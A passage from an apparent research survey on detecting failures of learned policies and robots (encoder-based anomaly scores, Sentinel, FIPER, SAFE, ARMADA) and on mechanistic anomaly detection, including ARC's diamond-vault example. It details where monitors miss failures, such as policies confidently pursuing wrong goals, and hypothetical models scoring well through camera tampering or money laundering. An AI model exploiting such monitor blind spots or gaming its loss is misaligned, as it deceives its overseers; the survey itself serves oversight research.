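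But those two networks differ in architecture and pretraining, a problem that comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning avoids. Fine-tuning on one narrow dataset raised its false alarms on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4% and lowered them on new classes from 79.7% to 61.9%. The network therefore got better at the distinctions its task required and worse at the others. The fine-tuned features may still contain the cues for those other distinctions, since scoring the features by Mahalanobis distance instead reduced the 25.4% to 18.5%.

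Results vary a lot by dataset. On butterflies, the frozen encoder had an AUROC of only 0.530 for species missing from the training set, compared with 0.815 for the same score computed on the fine-tuned ResNet. Butterfly species differ in small details of pattern, and an encoder with no butterfly training probably represents most of them only as butterflies. On clothing, the frozen encoder did slightly better than the ResNet, at 0.784 against 0.751.

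A moved coin is more like a new butterfly species than a change of domain, because the screen still shows the same game, with the same ledges and monsters in a new arrangement. The 79.7% is therefore probably a better guide to goal misgeneralization than the 0.9%, although Domain Bench contains no games or policies.

DINOv2 has also seen so many images that "other domains" may be familiar to it. Yang and colleagues tested this on two medical domains that they describe as unseen by DINOv2, colon tissue and chest X-rays. The frozen encoder distinguished them with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It is reassuring that the encoder succeeded on images it had reportedly not seen, but the test was fairly easy, since stained tissue and grey X-rays look very different and maximum probability on the fine-tuned ResNet had a false-alarm rate of only 3.3%.

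### Using both feature spaces

Yang and colleagues combine the two sets of features in a detector with two stages:

1. The frozen encoder turns the image into features, and the detector measures the distance to the 50th nearest training image.
2. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the distances among training images, the detector flags the image as coming from another domain.
3. Otherwise, a second detector scores the image using the classifier's own features and applies its own threshold.

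Averaging the two scores would be simpler, but they argue that each detector would then weaken the other where it does badly. In the two-stage design, the frozen encoder can raise a flag by itself, and it has no say over images that it considers familiar. False alarms changed as follows when they added the first stage:

| Classifier and second detector | Other domains | New classes in the same domain |
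|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 25.8% → 2.5% | 64.4% → 64.3% |
| ResNet-50, ReAct | 47.7% → 4.1% | 71.9% → 72.3% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 16.2% → 11.8% | 59.9% → 60.0% |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 25.4% → 3.2% | 61.9% → 65.2% |
| DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 18.5% → 2.9% | 62.5% → 62.1% |

ReAct clips large activations before scoring. The first stage improved every result on other domains, though one only modestly, and did almost nothing for new classes. The combination is clearly better than either detector alone if both new domains and new classes occur. It can't help with cases that both detectors miss, and the high false alarm rates on new classes suggest there are many.

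The first stage also flags about 1% of normal images by design. Tuning the second detector cannot remove these false alarms, and any that the second detector raises add to them.

The threshold is sensitive to unusual images in the trusted set. The rock dataset includes rock formations, close-ups and what appears to be a marble countertop, and its unusual images pushed the distance threshold to 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. With nearest neighbours as the second detector, false alarms on other domains were 52.5%. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile cut them to 27.9%. Ranking the images by the frozen encoder's distance alone gave only 6.6%, so the features separated the domains well, but a few odd training images had set the threshold too high. A game agent's trusted set could have the same problem if it included a few loading screens or glitches.

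### When the policy starts from the same encoder

Using a pretrained encoder for the detector gives less independence if the policy started from the same one, and robot policies often start from pretrained vision networks. *TACTIC* (Bien, Makowski and colleagues, 2026), for example, encodes the robot's camera images with a ResNet-18 that starts from ImageNet weights and then trains along with the policy. A detector that used an ImageNet ResNet-18 would share those starting weights.

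How much separate training matters depends on whether the policy's training changes the encoder. If the policy keeps the encoder frozen and the detector reads the same output, the detector and the policy miss exactly the same differences between inputs, so the encoder's pretraining gives the detector no advantage.

If the policy fine-tunes the encoder, a frozen copy of the original can still help. In the two-stage results for DINOv2, the first stage used the original weights of the network that the classifier had fine-tuned, and false alarms on other domains fell from 25.4% to 3.2%. The original weights preserved cues that fine-tuning had removed or obscured. A robot's designers already have the original weights, so using them adds only one extra pass per image.

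A frozen copy can't supply a cue that pretraining never captured. If the original weights don't distinguish two similar butterflies, for example, that gap may persist in both the copy and the policy unless the policy's training corrects it. An encoder with different pretraining might avoid some of these shared gaps, but it may not, since separately trained language models make correlated errors.

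### Similar-looking scenes can need different actions

An encoder can also respond to a visual difference without representing what that difference means for the task. Gupta and colleagues compared the policy's features with DINOv2's in their analogy experiments, but they used the features to retrieve similar training scenes, not to detect anomalies.

The pretrained encoder, DINOv2, worked well when the only change was a black cloth over the table. On the task of putting objects in a cup, it did about as well as the full method with an expert's instructions, while the policy's features did worse. DINOv2 matched pens with pens despite the new background.

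New objects were much harder. Retrieval with DINOv2 succeeded in 36.7% of sweeping runs, only one more run out of 30 than retrieval with the policy's features. It never succeeded on the cup task, so it did no better than the policy's features there either. In the sweeping task, DINOv2 got the crumpled napkin right because the napkin looks like the crumpled paper that the robot had learned to sweep to the recycling side. It failed on the other objects. Doritos, for example, belong with the M&Ms because both are organic waste, which their appearance doesn't show.

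The same gap would affect a detector. A piece of food that resembled paper would look as familiar as a napkin, but the robot would handle the napkin correctly and put the food on the wrong side.

### A comparison on robots

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors that use the policy's own encoder with detectors that use CLIP or a pretrained ResNet-18. In the Close Box task, two simulated mobile robots have 24 seconds to close a box with three lids. The policy learned from 50 demonstrations. For the shifted test, the researchers varied the box's size and proportions beyond the demonstrated range.

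All three detectors computed the Mahalanobis distance from the features of 50 successful runs, added it up over the run and raised a flag when the total exceeded a threshold. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the successful runs' totals, with each run measured against the other 49 to keep the totals realistic. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with new ones.

| Encoder | Failures caught, familiar boxes | Successes flagged, familiar boxes | Failures caught, new boxes | Successes flagged, new boxes | Time to flag a failure, new boxes |
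|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| CLIP | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 8.2 s |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 15.5 s |

The results for familiar boxes seem to be strong evidence for independent encoders, but the 25% detection rate is based on very few failures. Agia and colleagues' published rates for a related test on the same task fit 35 successes and 6 failures almost exactly. With a test of about that size and a 91% success rate, 25% could be one failure detected out of four. One in four is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 1% and 81%, and four in four with a rate as low as 40%. The figures are averages over three random seeds, so the pooled total may be closer to a dozen failures. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the whole gap, but there are other reasons to doubt the evidence.

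One is that the detectors add up scores over time. A successful run can end as soon as the box is closed, while a failed run continues to the time limit. The policy makes a decision every 0.8 seconds, so if an encoder gave every decision a score of 1, whatever the scene, a 16-second success would total 20 and a 24-second failure 30. A threshold of 25 would then catch every failure, even though the features contain no information. CLIP and ResNet-18 flagged the familiar failures after 15.7 and 17.9 seconds on average, late enough that elapsed time could explain much of their performance. The policy's encoder may have done worse because its totals varied more between successful runs, which would have raised its threshold.

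The encoders' inputs also differed. The policy's input was point clouds, which are 3D positions measured on the surfaces of objects, while CLIP and ResNet-18 took camera images. Agia and colleagues chose point clouds for the policy because a box that is 5% larger may look almost the same in an image. So the comparison can't separate the effect of independent training from that of a different input.

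With new boxes, the detector that read the policy's features flagged failed runs after only 1.6 seconds, so those features clearly contained the change. The detector using ResNet-18 took 15.5 seconds, not much less than with familiar boxes. The policy's encoder was the most sensitive of the three to this shift, probably because its input was better suited to measuring size.

That sensitivity did not help decide when the robot needed a mentor. All three detectors flagged every run with a new box, including the 41% that the policy completed, so the flags indicated only that the boxes had changed. Agia and colleagues explain that these detectors measure how unusual the scene is without considering what the policy does in it. Feature distance performed strongly in another of their tasks, pushing a T-shaped block into position, where unusual scenes and failure did coincide.

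### Watching the policy's plans instead

Agia and colleagues propose a monitor called Sentinel that ignores how unusual the scene is. One half of it, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), checks whether the policy keeps changing its plan. The policy predicts 16 actions at a time but carries out only the first four before planning again. Successive plans therefore overlap by 12 actions. At each decision, STAC does the following:

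1. It samples a batch of plans from the policy (32 for Close Box).
2. It compares the overlapping part of these plans with the same part of the previous batch, using a distance $\hat D$ between the two distributions.
3. It adds the result to a running total, $\eta_t = \sum_i \hat D_i$, and raises a flag if the total exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs.

Comparing distributions avoids false alarms when several plans are equally good. One of the distances they use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

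$$\hat D = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(a,b)]$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are plans from the old batch, $b$ and $b'$ are plans from the new one, and $k$ is near 1 for similar plans and near 0 for very different ones. For example, a robot might be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If half the plans in each batch go left and half go right, $\hat D = 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$, even though any two sampled plans may disagree. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, $\hat D = 1 + 1 - 0 = 2$.

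On Close Box, with familiar and new boxes together, STAC caught 99% of failures and flagged 6% of successes. With new boxes alone, it flagged only 7% of successes, while the feature-based detectors flagged all of them. STAC used only the policy's own output, but it did far better than two independent encoders because erratic planning was closely related to how this policy failed.

The advantage disappears when the policy fails consistently. In the Cover Object task, the robots have to spread a cloth over an object. When the researchers moved the object beyond its usual range, the policy tended to drop the cloth before reaching it, without hesitating. STAC caught 12% of the failures. It would probably also miss a CoinRun agent running steadily towards the wall.

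### A monitor that knows the task

For such failures, Sentinel's other half sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that reads images and text. The prompt describes the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model writes questions about the robot's motion, answers them from the video and decides whether the robot is failing. In the experiments, the monitor queried the model twice per run.

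This monitor is almost entirely independent of the policy. Its model was trained on different data for a different objective, takes a different input, and is given a description of the robot's task. On Cover Object, a majority vote over three prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 85% of failures and flagged 7% of successes. Adding STAC raised these figures to 88% and 11%.

The two halves seem to miss different failures. Separately, they caught 12% and 85% of failures. If their misses were independent, they would catch about 87% together, close to the observed 88%. In a version of Close Box where the policy mostly stalled or drifted off course, the halves caught 65% and 88%. Independent misses would give 96% together, which is what Agia and colleagues measured. The samples are small, but pairing a check on the policy's plans with a check on the robot's progress appears to avoid much of the correlation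 between misses that limits pairs of similar models.

The choice of model mattered in 2024. GPT-4o worked best on Close Box but flagged 95% of successful runs on Cover Object, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly on Close Box. GPT-4o flagged every Close Box run when it was given only the latest image instead of a video. Current models are far more capable, so these error rates are out of date.

On Close Box, GPT-4o's flags came about 21 seconds into the 24-second limit, and each reply took 14 seconds on average. Faster models and more frequent checks would reduce the delay, but a model still can't detect a lack of progress until some time has passed without progress. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) lists as a limitation that Sentinel detects failures as they occur and does not predict them, whereas a mentor who has to prevent an irreversible error must be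 called earlier.

An independent encoder could give that earlier warning because it can respond to the first unusual image. But it has no information about which unusual images will lead the policy to fail. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar situation would be right 59% of the time if the policy failed in 59% of them, as it did with the new boxes, but only 5% of the time if the policy handled 95% of them. Flagging everything unfamiliar therefore becomes less useful as policies improve, unless the remaining failures are serious enough to justify many unnecessary calls for help.

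A vision-language model can use the task description to judge what is relevant, so its value as a safety monitor depends partly on how that description is worded. If the prompt stated that the agent had to collect the coin, the model could detect the agent running past one. If the prompt said only "finish the level", the monitor, too, might treat an agent standing at the right-hand wall as successful.

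## Does unfamiliarity predict that the policy will fail?

An anomaly score measures how new a situation is, but asking the mentor is worthwhile only if the policy would fail without help. A policy can handle some new situations well and still make errors in familiar ones.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that designers should judge a monitor by whether it flags the model's errors. One of their examples is a CIFAR-10 classifier that is right on 93.7% of ordinary photographs and gets gradually worse as the images get brighter. Suppose a perfect novelty detector flags every brightened image and no ordinary one, so its AUROC for unfamiliar inputs is 1. With equal numbers of both kinds of image, it would do this well at catching errors:

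| Brightness factor | Flagged images that the classifier got right | Share of all errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | 55% | 88% |
| 4 | 38% | 91% |

At the mildest setting, four out of five flags are unnecessary, and a quarter of the errors still go unflagged because they are on ordinary photographs. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data. They conclude that good results at detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety and don't identify the monitor that catches errors best.

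Unfamiliarity guarantees an error when an image belongs to a class the classifier never learned, because every answer it can give is wrong. It rarely guarantees failure for an agent. *SAFE* (2025) studies vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. It cites success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. A detector that flagged every new task would call the mentor unnecessarily in 30–60% of them.

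### Why the policy's features might track failure

The case for using the policy's own features is that they change with whatever the policy uses to choose its actions. Suppose the layers after the features can change the action probabilities by at most $K$ times any change in the features:

$$\lVert \pi(s)-\pi(s')\rVert \;\le\; K\,\lVert \phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert$$

If a new scene has nearly the same features as a training scene, the policy will act nearly as it did in training. A new tablecloth that changes thousands of pixels but hardly changes the features can't disturb the policy, so a detector shouldn't flag it. Features far from the training data give no such assurance, because training did little to shape the policy's behaviour there.

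However, the bound doesn't guarantee that the old action is still right, so feature distance is better suited to predicting erratic behaviour than cases where the policy competently does the wrong thing.

Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, argue that detectors outside the policy may miss its true failure modes and raise too many flags. They retrain a navigation policy so that its encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each feature, with a penalty for straying from a standard Gaussian. The same penalty then serves as the anomaly score:

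$$g = \frac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

A feature with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the score, while one with mean 3 and variance 1 adds 4.5.

The test used 180 ten-second drives, half of which ended with a camera blackout, a blocked path or an obstacle suddenly close to the robot. The best version of the policy clearly outperformed a separate autoencoder, a normalizing flow and random network distillation. But it also used past frames, and models trained on images alone detected problems about as well. Training on actions mainly helped locate the cause of the problem in the image. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a detector needs the policy's features.

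The training objective is also a version of the information bottleneck, so it carries the risk of collapse that Yang and colleagues describe.

Wang and colleagues' robot first backs up or turns away from the part of the image that raised the score, and asks a person for help only if several attempts fail. When obstacles suddenly appeared at close range, the robot detected the problem and recovered in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 when it chose its recovery moves at random.

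### FIPER and the policy's uncertainty

Römer and colleagues tried to separate failure from benign novelty by combining a feature score with a sign of trouble in the policy's output. Their system, FIPER, works like this:

1. Random network distillation scores how unfamiliar the policy's features are.
2. The policy generates a batch of possible action sequences, and FIPER computes their entropy. If half the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the entropy is 0.69. If eight sequences all fall into different bins, it is 2.08.
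3. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps.
4. It raises a flag only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

They tested FIPER on three simulated tasks, with 50 successful runs each for fitting and calibration, and on two real ones with 10 each. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so 0.5 is chance. The best baseline on average was the flow score of Xu and colleagues, which also uses the policy's features:

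| Task | What changed in the shifted runs | Flow baseline | Features alone | Entropy alone | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | Block sizes, box positions | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | Block sizes, target position | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Its shape and size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Folding a rope (real) | Its starting shape and twist | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
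| Pushing a chair (real) | Its starting position | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

FIPER had the best average, but the feature score contributed less than its role in the design suggests. Entropy alone reached 0.74, and about four-fifths of FIPER's gain over that came from the chair task. Adding the feature score made almost no difference on the simulated tasks. The figures are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its performance on these same tasks.

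Both of FIPER's scores also clearly separated, on average, familiar runs that failed from unfamiliar runs that succeeded, as a failure predictor should. But a score can separate groups on average and still raise many false alarms. A baseline that clustered the policy's features had a larger average gap between successes and failures, yet it flagged 76% of successful runs.

Much depends on whether both scores must exceed their thresholds or only one:

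| Scores required | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Time to flag, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Separate percentile at each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both | One constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either | One constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either | Separate percentile at each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

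Requiring both works better at a similar detection rate, since the first row has far fewer false alarms than the fourth. But the first row, which is also the version used for the 0.78 average, would still call the mentor in about a third of successful runs. Römer and colleagues' conformal limit on false alarms applies only to the band and the constant threshold.

FIPER could easily miss a policy that confidently pursues a wrong goal, because the entropy would stay low. It would then raise no flag even if the features clearly showed that the coin had moved. Flagging when either score is high would catch that case but cause many more false alarms.

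### Learning what failure looks like

A detector can also learn from examples of failure. *SAFE* reports that a VLA's features on failed runs tend to gather in one region, even across different tasks. In one example, a robot's features entered this "failure zone" when it dropped a pot. The researchers trained small networks to predict failure from the features in the VLA's last layer, using only a label for whether each run succeeded. They then tested the networks on tasks they had held out. The table gives the average AUROC over four combinations of model and benchmark:

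| Score | Tasks used in training | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine distance | 0.813 | 0.739 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| Random network distillation | 0.746 | 0.660 |

On familiar tasks, SAFE's trained detector had almost no advantage over simple distances in the policy's features, which already tracked failure fairly well. On new tasks, its advantage over nearest neighbours came largely from one benchmark, where it scored 0.848 against 0.713. In another combination, nearest neighbours did better, at 0.846 against 0.804.

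Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *ActProbe* that a VLA's deeper features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a detector may learn what failure looks like in particular kitchens instead of how robots fail. Their alternative takes only the planned movements from the policy. It measures how much consecutive plans disagree where they overlap and how large the movements are, then gives both numbers to a small network along with the elapsed time and the task instruction.

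With only the first quarter of each run as input, SAFE's average AUROC fell from 0.765 on familiar tasks to 0.648 on new ones, across the four settings with both kinds of task. ActProbe's fell only from 0.760 to 0.738. This is good evidence that SAFE transfers poorly in some conditions, but it doesn't show that mixed features are the reason. Huang and colleagues also tested ActProbe without the task instruction on five categories of household task. Its average dropped from 0.768 to 0.673, close to SAFE's 0.657, so most of its advantage there came from the instruction.

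Neither detector worked well when moved from simulation to a real robot. ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 trials and SAFE in 5, while guessing by coin toss would be right in about 12.

Researchers can also separate mixed features before a detector uses them. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero. Ideally, each number tracks one feature, such as "gripper near the bowl". They name these features and keep a name only if it remains accurate on new runs. A simple model then predicts failure from which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off.

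Feature names can help explain an alarm. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the one for being near the bowl is not, the policy is probably closing the gripper too early. An observer who only saw the gripper miss the bowl couldn't distinguish this from a misjudged position.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model called π0.5 in simulation, moving and rotating objects until 30% of attempts failed. A detector using the named features had an AUROC of 0.991 and a false alarm rate of 3%, compared with 0.988 and 6% for one using the full activations. It flagged 99% of failures, but typically 10 steps after they began, so the flag would often come too late to prevent an irreversible error.

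On a real robot, the main version scored only 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, both compatible with chance. For another VLA, OpenVLA, the explanations gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, use a simpler signal that needs no examples of failure. They train a linear probe on π0.5's activations to predict $\tau$, the share of the task that remains, and compare this with the time elapsed:

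$$V(t) = \tau(t) - \left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the usual time to completion. If a task usually takes 100 steps, 40% of it should remain at step 60. If the probe's estimate of the remaining share is 90% at that step, then $V = 0.5$, which suggests that the robot is stuck.

Over whole runs on held-out tasks, this detector had an AUROC of 0.851, compared with 0.917 for SAFE and 0.719 for Mahalanobis distance. It did better than SAFE on types of disturbance that SAFE hadn't been trained on (0.960 against 0.894). The disturbances were noise, colour changes, blur and blocked views. These results are mainly about corrupted images, so they don't show how often the detector would flag a disturbed run that was going well.

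### Calling an operator from the policy's features

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots share a few human operators. A robot whose anomaly score exceeds its threshold joins a queue, and the next free operator takes control. If the robot has already spoiled the scene, for example by tipping over a cup of marbles, it moves back to an earlier position while a person restores the objects.

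The detector compares the policy's features over the whole run so far with those from each human demonstration. For every demonstration $n$, it finds the cheapest way to match moments $j$ of the run with moments $i$ of the demonstration, then keeps the lowest total:

$$\text{score} = \min_n \sum_{i,j} w^{(n)}_{ij}\,c^{(n)}_{ij}$$

The cost $c_{ij}$ is high when the features at two moments differ. The weights $w_{ij}$ describe the matching, and every moment of the run has the same total weight, so one odd frame in a long run has little effect.

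Yu, Lv and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of nearly 95% on four real tasks. A separate comparison on two of those tasks gave 94.5% for pouring marbles and 80.2% for hanging a mug. These results would average less than 94% even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, so the two sets of results probably come from different runs. On the mug task, the detector flagged 78% of failures and 18% of successes. A nearest-neighbour method that compared single moments had a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, so comparing whole runs helped.

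The policy's encoder started from DINOv2, so this detector benefits from broad pretraining as well as from the policy's own training. Its false alarms included a case where the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug but succeeded. After two rounds of further training on the operators' corrections, the share of time that needed human control fell by 23 percentage points. The remaining failures came mostly from misjudging how a mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held it, and corrections alone couldn't fix these errors.

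### Counting only good performance as familiar

Changing the trusted set can also make novelty a better predictor of failure. Guérin and colleagues found that removing the training images that the classifier got wrong improved monitors. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) applies a similar idea to control. A fast policy acts in familiar states, and a slow planner takes over when the Mahalanobis distance in the planner's feature space is high. In the "reward-gated" version, a state counts as familiar only if the fast policy earned at least as much reward there as the planner averages at the same time step.

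This version often made fewer calls to the planner without losing performance. On a set of simulated muscle-control tasks, it succeeded 39% of the time at 15.7 milliseconds per step, while a version that counted all visited states as familiar needed 31.4 milliseconds for the same success rate. But calling the planner on every tenth step did as well (40%) at 6.6 milliseconds per step.

On another set of tasks, mostly locomotion, reward gating had an average return of 744 with about 6.5 milliseconds per step, compared with 785 when all visited states counted as familiar and 743 for a fixed schedule. The confidence intervals overlap, so the safest conclusion is that reward gating has no consistent advantage.

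The benefit of asking for help also depends on the mentor's ability. On robot manipulation tasks, deliberately added noise and unexpected forces raised the share of steps handled by the planner from 39% to 82% in one version. The detector responded to the disturbances, but the planner could do little about them. Success was 49%, compared with 47% for the fast policy alone and 51% for the planner alone.

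Reward gating could help if a trusted set contains runs in which the policy pursued the wrong goal and earned less reward as a result. It wouldn't help in CoinRun, where running right earns full reward in every training level, so all the states on the way to the wall would count as familiar.

### Competent failures

In most of the failures in these studies, the robot performs the task badly, whereas in goal misgeneralization it would competently do the wrong thing. The robots drop objects, miss grasps, close their grippers too early or misjudge a changed shape. Huang and colleagues describe policies that hesitate, drift off task or take actions they can't undo. In some runs on new tasks, the robot may have competently done the wrong thing, but the published results don't count these cases separately.

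The closest case is a small test by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which π0.5 had to put a named fruit on a plate. When they changed the name in the instruction to another object in the scene, the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 runs. When they kept the instruction but swapped the fruit's position with another object's, it grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 runs and reached for the old location in the rest. Its movements were capable and directed throughout. This resembles the CoinRun agent's failure, because a memorized location had matched the instructed goal in training.

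The progress detector would probably miss this failure. Its probe gave almost the same readings on recorded demonstrations when the researchers changed the fruit in the instruction, so a robot approaching the wrong fruit would seem to be making normal progress. SAFE and FIPER might miss it too, though nobody reported testing them on these runs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained another probe on a deeper layer, with swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe stayed near "no progress" when the instruction didn't match the demonstration, and otherwise tracked progress. It was much less precise than the original, explaining 33% of the variation in progress on ordinary runs compared with 95%. The policy's activations therefore contained information about the mismatch even though the instruction didn't affect its actions. To use that information, the researchers had to anticipate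 this kind of mismatch and create examples of it.

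## Can a detector flag unusual reasoning when the input looks ordinary?

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) tries to flag outputs that a model produces for different internal reasons than on the trusted set. This differs from flagging unfamiliar inputs, because a model may process a strange input in its usual way, or an ordinary-looking one in a way it never used on the trusted set. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, means getting a model to reveal what it has worked out internally.

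### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses it to choose between plans for protecting the diamond. The model may predict images of a safe diamond because the diamond will be safe, or because a robber will swap in a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are identical, so the owner can't tell from them whether the diamond will be safe.

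The proposed detector works like this:

1. The designers collect a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and nobody has tampered with anything.
2. They find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why it predicts a safe diamond in these situations. For example, the model may represent a stable arrangement of atoms that reflects light in the same way from one frame to the next.
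3. For a new plan that also leads to a picture of a safe diamond, they measure how much of the prediction the same explanation accounts for.
4. If it accounts for too little, they reject the plan or ask for help.

Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom should fail this test. Normally the arrangement of atoms stays the same because small disturbances can't change it. In the robbery, a huge disturbance happens to leave an identical arrangement behind.

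Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give a more formal version. Let $L(x, M(x))$ be the loss of a model $M$ on input $x$, which is low when the output looks good. An estimator $\mathbb{G}$ takes a formula and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns its best estimate of the formula's value. The arguments explain the model's training performance if

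$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[L(x, M(x))] \mid \Pi\big)$$

is low, as the true average is. A new input $x^*$ is then a mechanistic anomaly if the model's loss on it is low but $\mathbb{G}(L(x^*, M(x^*)) \mid \Pi)$ is high.

Suppose the average training loss is 0.1, and the loss on a new input is also 0.1. If the loss predicted from the arguments is 0.11, the arguments explain the good result. If the predicted loss is 2.5, something else must have produced it. One of the paper's examples is a financial assistant that scores well in training by making good investments, and later scores well by laundering money in a way the loss doesn't penalize.

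### How much must the explanation cover?

A trusted set may contain a little undetected tampering, and a complete explanation of the behaviour on that set would then include tampering as a normal reason. The Alignment Research Center therefore allows for a small share $\varepsilon$ of bad reasons. The detector considers every partial explanation that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted set, and flags a new case if any of these explanations fails to account for the behaviour in that case.

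Suppose a safe picture has four possible reasons, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%:

| Reason for the safe picture | Share of trusted cases | Share explained without it | New case that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal the diamond | 95% | 5% | Accepted |
| The lock held | 4.94% | 95.06% | Accepted |
| A guard dog chased the robber away | 0.05% | 99.95% | Flagged |
| Someone tampered with the cameras | 0.01% | 99.99% | Flagged |

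The dog case is a false alarm. In the extreme, a billion equally common reasons could each fall below the tolerance, and the detector would flag even ordinary cases. ARC considers such false alarms manageable as long as new cases resemble the trusted ones.

Mark Xu, an ARC researcher, argues more specifically in an interview with Filan that if new cases come from the same distribution as a clean set of a million examples, the detector can flag every mechanism absent from that set, and false alarms should stay around one in a million.

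That holds for any one mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can account for a large share of new cases. If there were ten million equally likely mechanisms, about 90% of new cases would use one that had not appeared in the first million examples. Xu's estimate therefore requires that a model handles most new events with a fairly small number of general mechanisms. In one of his examples, a model has learned to add. If it uses the same algorithm to add larger numbers than it has ever seen, the detector shouldn't flag it.

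### Arguments that are weaker than proofs

The scheme needs a definition of "explanation" that a computer can use. A mathematical proof would be ideal, but useful proofs about large networks seem out of reach. ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, which gives a best guess that later arguments can change.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, base such guesses on the rule that two quantities are unrelated until an argument connects them:

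$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

For example, a random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we treat $x$ and $x+2$ as independent, both are prime with probability $1/(\ln N)^2$, so there should be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and adding this argument reduces the estimate to a single pair, 2 and 3.

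The default estimate for a neural network treats its internal quantities as independent, which works fairly well for random weights. A trained network does far better on its task than this estimate predicts. Each heuristic argument adds to the estimate a correlation that training created, until the estimated loss is close to the real one. The main difference from interpretability research is that a person doesn't have to understand the arguments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis, suggests learning the arguments by gradient descent while the network trains.

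Nobody has found an estimator that handles such arguments sensibly. The method in the 2022 paper tracks some correlations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariances of $X$ with $Y$ and of $Y$ with $Z$ are 0.9, and the covariance of $X$ with $Z$ is unknown. The method then estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-2Y+Z)^2] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2$$

although a square can't be negative. Misleading selections of arguments are another problem. If an argument computes only the positive terms of a long sum, it is valid as far as it goes but makes the estimate worse. In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to require that an estimator can't predict its own errors, and they were not satisfied with any of them.

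### Approximate signals of mechanism

A practical detector may not need a perfect definition of an anomalous mechanism. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that no definition is generally accepted and that finding one may be the largest part of the problem. They propose building progressively harder tests and improving detection methods against them. Each test has a function to monitor, trusted inputs on which the function is assumed to behave normally, and untrusted inputs for the detector to classify.

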